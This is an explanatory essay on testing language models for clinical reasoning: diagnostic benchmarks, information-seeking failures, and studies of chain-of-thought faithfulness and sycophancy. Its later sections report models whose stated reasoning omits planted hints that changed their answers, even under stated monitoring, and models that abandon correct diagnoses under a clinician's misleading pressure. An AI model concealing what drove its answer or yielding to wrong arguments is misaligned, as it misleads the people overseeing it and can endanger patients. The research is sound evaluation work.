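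At triage, the model was right about nine more patients than the better of the two physicians, and at admission it was right about two more. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. The two graders gave identical scores to only 54 percent of the lists, so the exact percentages are less reliable than they look. Even so, the results are good evidence that the model could produce a list of diagnoses from ordinary hospital records at least as well as an experienced doctor reading the same text.

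### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach the right diagnosis through bad reasoning. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguish the outcome of reasoning (the conclusion) from "reasoning behaviour" (the logic that leads to it). They criticise the great majority of work on medical language models for looking only at outcomes. The logic also matters to a doctor who has to justify a treatment.

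Brodeur and colleagues graded the argument with R-IDEA, a ten-point scale designed for doctors' notes. It gives up to four points for a summary that interprets the case, two for a ranked list of diagnoses, two for explaining how the findings support the top diagnosis, and two for discussing the alternatives. Before the scan, a doctor writing a good note on the 75-year-old might pick out the sudden breathlessness and fast heartbeat, rank a lung clot above pneumonia, explain how a clot would cause those symptoms, and list findings that would point to pneumonia instead.

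The model wrote 80 such notes, one for each of four stages in 20 teaching cases, and 78 got full marks. GPT-4 got full marks on 47 of 80, experienced physicians on 28 of 80, and doctors in specialist training on 16 of 72. The two graders agreed on almost every score.

But R-IDEA measures what someone has written down. An experienced doctor may think of pneumonia, dismiss it for a good reason and leave it out of the note, which lowers the score without making the decision any worse. A model can easily write out every step. On the same teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many of the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on the first list, which is the measure that matters most for safety. The model's median was 92 percent, not significantly better than the doctors' or GPT-4's, even though its notes were far better.

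The management score of 89 percent against 34 raises a different problem. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critical letter to *Science*, allenlimd points out that the scoring guide mostly adds points and rarely withholds them for bad ideas. One question, about a patient who is losing weight, offers 19 points across 22 items. Ordering a CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food, and unnecessary tests don't lower the score. For a patient with Crohn's disease in one of the journal's puzzles, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

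This is a good objection, but it doesn't explain all the results. GPT-4 can also write long lists, and it earned less than half of o1-preview's score under the same guide. In the emergency experiment, nobody could list more than five diagnoses, and the model was still ahead at triage. allenlimd also objects that most of the physicians' scores came from earlier studies with different graders, which is a reason to distrust the exact size of the gaps. That doesn't apply to the emergency experiment, where the same graders scored the model and the doctors.

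The model's shrinking lead in the emergency experiment is harder to interpret. allenlimd takes it to mean that the model is good at listing possibilities when facts are scarce but has little advantage once they are available. A full set of test results may also make the diagnosis easier for everyone, leaving less room for a lead. With 76 patients, the lack of a significant difference at admission doesn't show that the model and the doctors performed equally well.

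In practice, long lists of investigations cost money and can harm patients. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarizes a comparison over 200 cases in which language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. A scoring guide that subtracted points for needless tests would probably have narrowed the gap in management.

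### Making the system ask for the evidence

In the experiments described so far, someone else had already gathered the facts. Microsoft designed a test in which the system has to gather them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains how it works, using 304 cases from the same series of puzzles:

1. The system, or a doctor taking the same test, reads a short abstract of the case.
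2. It asks a question about the patient's history or examination, or orders a test.
3. A separate language model called the Gatekeeper, which has the full case, reveals the finding if the request was explicit and otherwise keeps it back.
4. The simulation adds the estimated cost of the tests and of the visits to a doctor.
5. The system goes on asking until it commits to a diagnosis, and the researchers score both the diagnosis and the total cost.

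Microsoft's entry, MAI-DxO, is a program that has an existing language model play a panel of physicians with different roles, who propose diagnoses and argue about them. Between rounds, the program estimates what further tests would cost. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system updates its hypotheses and plans as results come in. This resembles the cycle of guessing, testing and revising that led Dr. Parker's team to the lung scan.

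*Science* published the results in October 2026. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of the puzzles correctly, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Generalist physicians got 22 percent right without references and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report, traces those cases to MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of US emergency records, and puts the system's costs at a third to a half of the doctors'. Xi describes the opposite result on costs. One likely reason is that MAI-DxO, unlike a model that only gives advice, has to take costs into account at every round.

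The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because patients with such puzzling diseases normally go to specialists or a team, and neither took part. In the version that Microsoft announced in 2025, the physicians had no access to textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to Medical Economics. The 2026 study allowed references, which made the comparison fairer. It shows that the system beats a generalist working alone on cases that a generalist would normally refer to someone else, but we can't tell from it how the system would do against a hospital team. The emergency result is more relevant to everyday care, since generalists do see such patients.

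Results depend heavily on the underlying model. Microsoft tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. IT之家 attributes much of the improvement to stronger models, with the panel arrangement adding to it. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the arrangement added little in the emergency cases.

The simulation also makes gathering information easier than it is on a ward. The Gatekeeper answers clear questions from a finished case file. A real patient may be too breathless to talk or may forget to mention a drug, and a result may arrive after the doctor has had to act. Every puzzle has an unusual diagnosis, so a system that suspects rare diseases too readily will be wrong less often than it would be in general practice. The test also stops at the diagnosis, so it doesn't cover difficult decisions like Dr. Parker's, which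 came afterwards.

### Stopping the search too early

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, followed cases beyond the first diagnosis and got less impressive results. They wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each with three rounds covering a first outpatient visit, a hospital stay and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round a model could request one piece of information at a time, such as a biopsy or a genetic test, and could stop at any point to give a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

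The test covered 32 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 68 percent overall, compared with an average of 56 percent. The models were better at naming a diagnosis (67 percent) than at planning treatment (59 percent), and all of them were worst at listing the alternatives (44 percent on average).

Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). A more capable model may both ask more and reason better, so this doesn't prove that asking more questions would raise a given model's score. Still, the models left important facts unexamined. They obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last, when the genetic results that help determine the treatment became available. Some models asked for just one or two items in that round.

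When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, it was still wrong or incomplete in the last round 66 percent of the time. About half of the correct first diagnoses also lost full credit by the end, but mostly because the standard had risen. An answer of "acute myeloid leukemia" could earn full marks at first, but the last round also required the genetic subtype and the level of risk. Braitsch and colleagues compare the persistent mistakes to those that inexperienced doctors make, such as settling on one plausible explanation and ending the search. M3 Global Research reports that in another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, models also settled on a diagnosis too soon when several were possible.

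Braitsch and colleagues also used R-IDEA to score the chains of thought of the 17 models that showed them in full. Ninety-one percent of these texts scored at least six out of ten, a proposed threshold for high-quality reasoning, and a separate check found reasoning errors in only 9 percent. A text could do well on both measures by reasoning well from the facts the model had requested, even if the model had never requested the decisive one. A reader who sees only the argument may have no way to notice the omission.

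Their abstract says that the quality of the reasoning was "decorrelated" from accuracy, which overstates the case. Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56. Squaring this gives 0.31, so differences in reasoning scores statistically account for about 31 percent of the variation in accuracy between models. For Dr. Parker, a well-argued answer is therefore some evidence that the model is good, but rather weak evidence that this answer is right.

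No doctors took the test, so it can't show whether specialists would have done better. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the reasoning, although both were among the models under test. GPT-5 Mini's scores agreed well with those of a hematologist, who had also written the cases. All the models worked from the same instructions, without the kind of panel that MAI-DxO sets up. Braitsch and colleagues cite work in which adding a model that argues the opposite side raised accuracy on hard cases from zero to 76 percent. Some of the failure may therefore come from how people set the models up.

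### Acting when the guidelines run out

Asking for the right facts is of limited use if a model can't make a decision once it has them. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 92 questions about lung cancer, based on a US treatment guideline. The questions are divided into four levels, from lowest to highest. The first requires a model to recall a fact, such as how soon to recheck a small lung nodule. The second requires an explanation, such as why some nodules are more common in younger women who don't smoke. The third requires a decision about a described patient whom the guideline fully covers, and the fourth requires a decision where the evidence is sparse or conflicting.

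OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.72 out of 1 for recall, 0.70 for explanation and 0.68 for decisions within the guideline, but 0.45 for decisions under uncertainty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the other models tested, all scored below 0.35 for decisions under uncertainty. Claude Opus 4 scored only 0.42 even for decisions within the guideline.

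The treatment of the 75-year-old belongs at the top level because the evidence on small clots is mixed. A model could explain very well how anticoagulants work and still give poor advice on whether this patient should take one.

But only seven questions tested this level. One answer going from zero to full marks would move the average by 0.14, more than half of GPT-5's drop from explanation. A right answer is also harder to define when the guideline gives only partial support, so some of the lost points may reflect reasonable disagreement with the scoring guide, which an AI system wrote. In a check, clinicians agreed with 90 percent of the automatic judgments. Chen and colleagues compared the models with one another and not with doctors, who may well do worse under uncertainty too. The drop is plausible and appeared in all five models, but seven questions are too few to estimate its size.

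Chen and colleagues also altered the questions. Adding irrelevant details lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on decisions within the guideline only from 0.62 to 0.60, but adding a false premise lowered it to 0.33. Hospital records contain false statements too. If an old note wrongly said that the 75-year-old had never had a serious bleed, a model that accepted the note would reason soundly from a false premise to the full dose.

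Developers have since replaced all five of these models. Scores can go out of date quickly, as when o1-preview more than doubled GPT-4's result on the management cases. Newer models also did better on the whole in the blood cancer test. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong or incomplete first diagnoses, and Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight. Braitsch and colleagues nevertheless call the best score of 68 percent a "ceiling" and doubt that larger models alone will get past it. The improvement across models in their own test is some reason to question their view, and so is MAI-DxO's success at asking questions with the later GPT-5.5, although MAI-DxO faced different cases and had help from the panel arrangement. Researchers would have to test the newest models on the same blood cancer cases and the same questions about uncertain decisions to find out whether they have closed either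 gap.

### From written cases to patients

These tests support the claim that, given an adequate written description, a good language model can propose likely diagnoses and argue for them at least as well as many doctors. That is one part of clinical reasoning, and a doctor at the bedside also has to produce the description. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience quoted by Science Media Centre, points out that o1 did not see any images, a heart tracing or the patient.

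Brodeur and colleagues make the same point in their article. Adam Rodman, a physician and one of its senior researchers, went further in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. He thinks models are very good at combining information that a physician has selected, and at collecting information from a patient in conversation. He considers them poor at the rest of the work, such as examining patients, hearing hesitation in a patient's voice and calling other people to find out what happened. Dr. Parker may learn more about the patient's fear of bleeding from a pause in conversation than from anything in the record.

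Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also quoted by Science Media Centre, criticizes Brodeur and colleagues for not analyzing which patients the model got wrong. Its mistakes might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who speak little English, and an average over 76 patients would hide that. Brodeur and colleagues concede that performance may vary with patients and places they did not examine, and that cases tidied up for teaching may make a model look better than it is. Rodman answers the second concern with the emergency experiment, which suggests that the model's diagnostic ability is more than an artifact of written cases. That is a reasonable reply, but the records came from one academic hospital and the experiment tested only diagnosis.

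The claims have become more modest. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues called the model's abilities "superhuman" in an earlier version of the work, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). In the *Science* version, they dropped the word and wrote that the model outperformed physicians. Carneiro thought even the press release was too optimistic, because it referred to emergency room decisions when the model had only given second opinions on a diagnosis.

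Patient values are harder to test this way, because an answer key normally has to be the same for everyone with the same medical facts. If a scoring guide gave a point for full-dose anticoagulation in a case like the 75-year-old's, a model that asked about the patient's bad experiences with these drugs and then recommended monitoring would lose the point, even if its advice suited this patient better. Joseph Alderman, an anesthetist quoted by Science Media Centre, says that the right treatment for one patient may be wrong for another with very similar medical facts. The main scores in these studies don't measure whether a model's advice changes appropriately with the patient's wishes, but researchers could test this by writing cases in which only those wishes differ.

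None of these studies measured whether patients did better, either. An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment in time. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and a more accurate list of diagnoses may not change those decisions. If Dr. Parker would order the lung scan anyway, the model's correct suggestion of a clot makes no difference. A wrong suggestion could lead to a needless scan.

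To learn about outcomes, researchers would have to follow patients whose care involved the model and similar patients whose care didn't, and count deaths, serious bleeds and other harms. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in live care. Microsoft has arranged a study of MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied the emergency records for the o1 experiment. 박 reports that work on it has begun with patients in the emergency department and on the wards, while EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes it as planned. Neither reports any results. Begeek says that the study will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors'. That would test the system on patients whose records are still incomplete, but researchers would also have to compare what happened to the patients to show whether the advice helped them.

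## Checking whether a model's stated reasoning supports its answer

Dr. Parker can use test scores to estimate how often a model is right, but not to tell whether it is right about the 75-year-old. To judge that, Parker would naturally turn to the argument that came with the recommendation. Parker can ask whether the argument's statements are true and relevant, whether the recommendation follows from them, and whether they played any part in producing it.

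An argument can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose the model recommends the full dose because the clot blocks a main artery of the lung. That would be a strong reason if it were true, but the scan shows a small clot in a minor branch. Suppose instead that the model says only that the clot is confirmed and that untreated clots are dangerous. Both claims are true, but they aren't enough to justify the full dose because they leave out the risk of bleeding.

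A third fault is harder to spot because nothing in the model's answer would reveal it. The answer recommends monitoring on the grounds that the clot is small and the patient has bled before. Both grounds are true, and they make a decent argument. But Parker had typed "I'm inclined to monitor" above the question, and the model would have recommended whatever Parker was inclined to do.

In that last case the stated reasoning is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from quality. If a model chose the full dose only because of the 30 percent death rate for lung clots in general, and wrote exactly that, its reasoning would be faithful but would still have given Parker a poor argument.

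### Answers that don't follow from the reasoning

*Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) tested the model DeepSeek R1 on 100 medical exam questions and examined the reasoning behind its seven wrong answers. One question concerned a patient whose leg had suddenly lost its blood supply. The model identified the problem, recognized an irregular heartbeat as the likely source of a clot, and argued for surgery to remove it. This reasoning was sound, but the correct answer was a heparin drip, which comes before surgery. In another case, the model named the correct enzyme but reversed one of the enzyme's properties in the final step, which led to the wrong answer. A reader who skimmed either explanation would have seen mostly correct medical reasoning.

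Moëll and colleagues also found that errors were more common when the reasoning was longer, and they suggest treating answers with under 5,000 characters of reasoning as more reliable. Seven errors are too few to support that threshold. Hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

A model's answer may seem not to follow from its stated reasoning only because a premise is missing. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 language models stories about two patients who need the same kidney. One patient has no history of harmful behavior, while the other has a history of, for example, heavy drinking. The models rated the second patient's responsibility for that behavior at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people in an earlier study averaged 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the first patient, but the models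 mostly chose to allocate it at random. When allowed to reason at length, most models held the second patient more responsible, yet if anything they became more willing to allocate the kidney at random.

The models' random choice is consistent with their judgment that a patient was responsible for the illness. That judgment would count against giving the patient the kidney only if responsibility should matter when treatment is scarce, and the models rejected that premise, rating allocation by behavior as unfair. Equal treatment is also a standard principle for sharing out scarce care. Hosseini and colleagues interpret the gap between judgment and choice as a stable moral position, not a failure of processing. The models were playing survey participants, however, so they might advise a doctor differently.

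Parker's model also leaves out a premise, which is how bad a clot and a bleed would each be for this patient. Parker should ask what the model assumed before deciding whether the recommendation follows. If the model's answer is that it treated the two as equally bad, Parker can substitute the patient's own view and check whether the recommendation still follows. However, the model may have generated that answer only because Parker asked, in which case the assumption played no part in the original recommendation.

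### Planting a hint and looking for it in the text

Researchers usually test faithfulness from the outside, because it is hard to interpret what happens inside a model directly. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that could sway the model but isn't medical evidence, such as a remark that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. If the stated reasoning then cites only medical facts, it has left out the probable cause. The usual measure of faithfulness is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. In Parker's case, the hint might be a line in the record noting that the head of department favors the full dose.

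In 2025 Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a doctor can't assume that a thorough explanation is candid. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time, which isn't surprising if the training rewards only the final answer.

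Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 general and scientific questions. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, so low faithfulness isn't a fixed feature of language models. Using a keyword search, Young also found that about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers did. The search was crude, but the gap is large, and a doctor often sees only the answer or a summary of the notes. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so the exact percentages depend on the method.

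*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how hints affected three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51 percent of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. These results partly measure obedience, since a user who writes that the correct answer is B might expect the model to take that seriously. But this excuses following the hint more than it excuses giving a purely medical explanation afterwards.

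A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is less convincing. They had each model quote the words in the question that each step of its reasoning relied on, then blanked out those words one step at a time. Removing a step changed the answer only about 10 percent of the time. But a step can matter without being indispensable. Breathlessness, chest pain and a fast heartbeat all point to a lung clot, and a doctor who ignored any one of them would still suspect it. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, meaning that it corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

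Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger medical test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changing clinical facts such as the patient's age, the severity of an illness or whether a symptom was present. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", one small model still wrote about the acute illness and chose the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9 percent of such edits left the answer unchanged and the new detail unmentioned in the reasoning.

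The models were usually right to keep their original answers, which makes this figure less damning. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible, or at least not clearly wrong, in 98.5 percent of them. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that the answer changed after about 19.5 percent of the edits, and that the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only about 15 percent of those cases. The models also changed their answers about as often after harmless edits, such as an added irrelevant sentence, so many of the changes were probably reactions to the wording rather than the medicine.

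Xu and colleagues also cut the model's reasoning short, or deleted and altered steps, and then let the model continue to an answer, but accuracy barely changed. In nine models, asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve accuracy over asking for the answer alone. But most of these models were small or old, and a model may be able to answer an exam question from memory. The steps could matter more in a case that the model has to work out, as Parker's may be.

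Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 newer models, some of them very large, using hints about a user's preferences, such as political or ethical leanings. They counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. All 15 models stated this less often when the hint appeared in a document returned by a software tool than when it appeared in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

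Gema and colleagues calculate how often an influence goes unstated:

share of answers with an unstated influence = share that follow the hint × (1 − share of those that state it)

If a model follows the hint half the time and its stated reasoning mentions the hint in 30 percent of those cases, then 35 percent of all its answers follow the hint without mentioning it. These topics weren't medical, but medical products also fetch documents. If an old note in a patient's record contains a specialist's opinion, a model might adopt that opinion and present it as its own analysis.

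Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, Parker might ask whether the clot was the greater danger, then whether a bleed was, and get a well-argued yes to both. Models trained to think at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

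Wang and colleagues claim that visible steps make a model's reasoning traceable. If that means a reader can trace an answer back to its causes, these experiments count against the claim. They don't show that stated reasoning is usually made up, and the best of Young's models mentioned hints about nine times in ten. Parker can run a small version of the test by deleting the past bleeding from the description and asking again. If the recommendation stays the same over several tries, the model's statement about weighing the bleeding probably had little influence on it.

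### When the doctor's opinion is the hint

In practice, the hint a model is most likely to receive is the opinion of the doctor using it. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft studied its effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test eight models at different settings for how long they reason, making 21 variants in all. Each variant received each case first alone, then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. The expert version of the list included the right diagnosis, while the misleading version omitted it and added next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous.

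The models' answers shifted toward the clinician's despite the instruction. After the expert list, the share of runs in which at least three of a model's diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 65.8 to 93.5 percent, and the same measure for next steps rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent. The models also included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of this gain must be copying, because the right diagnosis was on the list. After the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost none for Gemini 3 Pro.

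Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated, at least once, 77.8 percent of the suggestions that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1 percent. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average for these suggestions from 32.1 to 5.3 percent, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

A second opinion is valuable mainly because it is independent. Suppose Parker and the model each pick the better of two treatments 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are then both right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time. If the model copies Parker's answer half the time, their agreement is right only 86 percent of the time, not much better than Parker's 80 percent alone. The model's text would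 read the same either way, and Parker would probably feel just as reassured.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model had picked a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had picked the right one. The table shows how often the models switched in each case. The last column divides the switch rate when the clinician was right by the rate when the clinician was wrong, which gives a rough likelihood ratio for how strongly a switch supports the hypothesis that the clinician is right.

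| Model | Switched after a correct argument | Switched after a misleading argument | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, without extended reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-80B, with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

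If Parker wins an argument with GPT-4o, Parker has learned nothing about who was right. Lopez and colleagues call the reasoning versions of GPT-5 "dogmatic" because they seldom give way, even to correct arguments, but their resistance makes it more informative when they do. If Parker thought beforehand that both sides were equally likely to be right, persuading GPT-5 with extended reasoning would raise the probability that Parker is right to about 81 percent. Failing to persuade it would lower that probability only to about 44 percent, since this model usually keeps its answer anyway. These numbers come from difficult published cases with scripted arguments, so they are only a guide to what would happen on a ward.

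Unexpectedly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a right diagnosis less often when the clinician argued for a wrong one (42.9 percent of cases) than when the clinician merely asserted it (73.9 percent). Perhaps the model found flaws in the argument, but Lopez and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism. GPT-5 without extended reasoning, by contrast, abandoned right diagnoses more often when the clinician supplied an argument.

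Simple changes to the prompt can reduce the problem. Lopez and colleagues tested three models with prompts that opened with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning." This largely restored the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of the expert lists. For models that are easily swayed, they recommend that doctors get the model's answer before revealing their own. Parker could do that by describing the 75-year-old without mentioning a preference for monitoring.

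### Whether the model's route to its answer matters

Some philosophers think doctors should worry less about how a system reaches its answers. Alex John London, whom Lim and colleagues cite on the accuracy of opaque systems, argues that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors were justified in prescribing these drugs because experience or trials had shown that they helped. Relying on a plausible explanation has also harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed that it didn't. And experienced doctors often can't fully explain their own judgments. London concludes that choosing a less accurate system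 because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths, and that careful testing matters more than ease of understanding.

London's argument is strong where the testing covers the decision at hand. In a well-known counterexample, a system that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction fitted the data, but a doctor who used it to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients. A defender of London would be right in principle to reply that the system also needed testing for that decision, but someone had to understand what the system was relying on to see that need.

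The comparison with drugs also fits language models less well than it fits older software. A model's recommendation can change with what the doctor types, whereas aspirin works the same way whatever the doctor expects. A trial of the model alone therefore doesn't validate the model and the doctor together. Test results are scarce for decisions like Parker's, where the guidelines leave the choice open. Without such results, London's argument gives Parker little reason to follow the model.

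Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to provide what people want from explanations of decisions about individual patients, such as trust, transparency and protection against bias. They wrote before doctors had chatbots, when a typical method marked the features that had most influenced a prediction. Afolabi and colleagues, drawing on their work, say that knowing which features mattered doesn't reveal what the system had learned about them, and can create an illusion of humanlike reasoning. A language model's explanation could create a stronger illusion because it reads like a colleague's reasoning.

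Lim and colleagues defend showing doctors a system's reasons by considering what happens without them. Suppose a highly accurate system disagrees with Parker, a doctor, and gives no reasons. Overruling it will probably leave the patient worse off on average, but deferring means acting against a considered judgment without learning what was wrong with it. Parker might also make up a reason for the system's advice, deceiving both doctor and patient. If Parker can see how the system reached its recommendation, Parker can examine the reasoning and perhaps learn from it. In one of their examples, a system linked creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, to outcomes in some cardiac arrest patients, and researchers went on to develop a new score for choosing treatment.

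They don't claim that this always outweighs accuracy, and they accept that a doctor in an emergency may have no time for it. Their defense also covers only faithful explanations. The hint experiments give reason to doubt that language models' stated reasoning is faithful, so the defense doesn't yet cover most of what Parker reads on the screen.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, defends a lower standard for explanations. It argues that even approximate ones can improve users' working understanding of an opaque system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy has to be settled by experiments with doctors. The claim about understanding is plausible for the older methods. These fit a simpler function closely to the opaque system's outputs, according to a critique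 by Boris Babic and colleagues reported in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Researchers can measure how close that fit is, but a language model's argument for the full dose comes with no such measurement.

### Using a reason that did not produce the answer

The claim about justifying decisions doesn't depend on faithfulness in the same way. Suppose Parker has overlooked that damaged kidneys clear some anticoagulants slowly, which raises the risk of bleeding, and the model mentions it. Parker can check the patient's kidney tests and a drug reference. If they confirm the point, it is a reason for caution, whatever produced the model's recommendation. Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't drive the answer, but note that it may still help a reader check the answer.

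But the kidney point supports only the conclusions that follow from it. By checking it, Parker learns more about this patient's risk, but not whether the model's recommendation deserves trust. The same limit applies when a reason fails. Suppose Parker finds that the high death rate for untreated clots doesn't apply to such a small one. If that rate led the model to recommend the full dose, the recommendation has lost its support. If something else did, Parker still doesn't know whether the advice was good and can judge it only by the model's record on similar cases.

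Unfaithful reasons are also risky to reuse. Lim and colleagues point out that a justification written after a decision may fit that decision but predict badly in new cases, because nobody has tested it as a way of reaching answers. If Parker's hospital noticed that the model often cited recent bleeding when it advised against anticoagulants, and turned this into a rule for its doctors, the model's accuracy would not be evidence that the rule was accurate.

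Parker can check and use the model's reasons without relying on its verdict. One way is to ask the model, in separate conversations, for the strongest case for the full dose and the strongest case for monitoring, and then check the facts in both. It wouldn't matter that neither text recorded how the model would have chosen, because Parker would make the decision.

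## Judging when to rely on a model's reasoning

Dr. Parker won't always have time to check every fact behind the model's advice, and must then decide how much weight to give the recommendation itself. Parker could trust it too much and adopt the model's mistakes, or trust it too little and ignore advice that is better than Parker's own judgment. Models made doctors more accurate in some recent trials and misled them in others.

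### Gains from good advice and losses from bad advice

Suppose a doctor and a model separately diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 60 patients and both are wrong about 12. Only the model is right about 20, and only the doctor is right about 8. The doctor is therefore 68 percent accurate and the model 80 percent. All the numbers in this part are illustrative and don't come from a trial.

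If the doctor now sees the model's answers, switching to them changes the score only for the 28 patients about whom exactly one of the two was right. Let *a* be the share of cases where only the model is right (0.20) and *b* the share where only the doctor is right (0.08). Let *r* be the rate at which the doctor switches when only the model is right, and *s* the rate at which the doctor switches when only the doctor is right. Then:

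change in accuracy = *ar* − *bs*

The table shows three ways of responding to the model, and what happens if a worse model raises *b* to 0.25.

| Doctor's response | *r* | *s* | Change if *b* = 0.08 | Change if *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches sometimes | 0.5 | 0.3 | +7.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Always follows the model | 1 | 1 | +12 points | −5 points |
| Switches selectively | 0.8 | 0.1 | +15.2 points | +13.5 points |

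With the better model, the doctor who switches sometimes improves from 68 to 75.6 percent, but the model alone would have scored 80 percent. A doctor who always follows the model matches its accuracy, which helps only if the model is more accurate than the doctor. The selective doctor reaches 83.2 percent, higher than either the doctor or the model alone, by accepting most of the model's corrections and keeping most of the answers that only the doctor had right. The selective doctor also gains a lot from the worse model, so a model that is wrong more often than the doctor can still help a doctor who can tell good advice from bad.

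As models improve, it becomes harder for doctors to do better than the model alone by choosing which advice to accept. For the doctor and model together to beat the model alone, the doctor has to get more patients right by refusing bad advice than he or she gets wrong by refusing good advice. If only the doctor was right about 2 patients in 100, and *a* stayed at 0.20, the doctor would have to accept more than 90 percent of the model's corrections, even if he or she never accepted bad advice.

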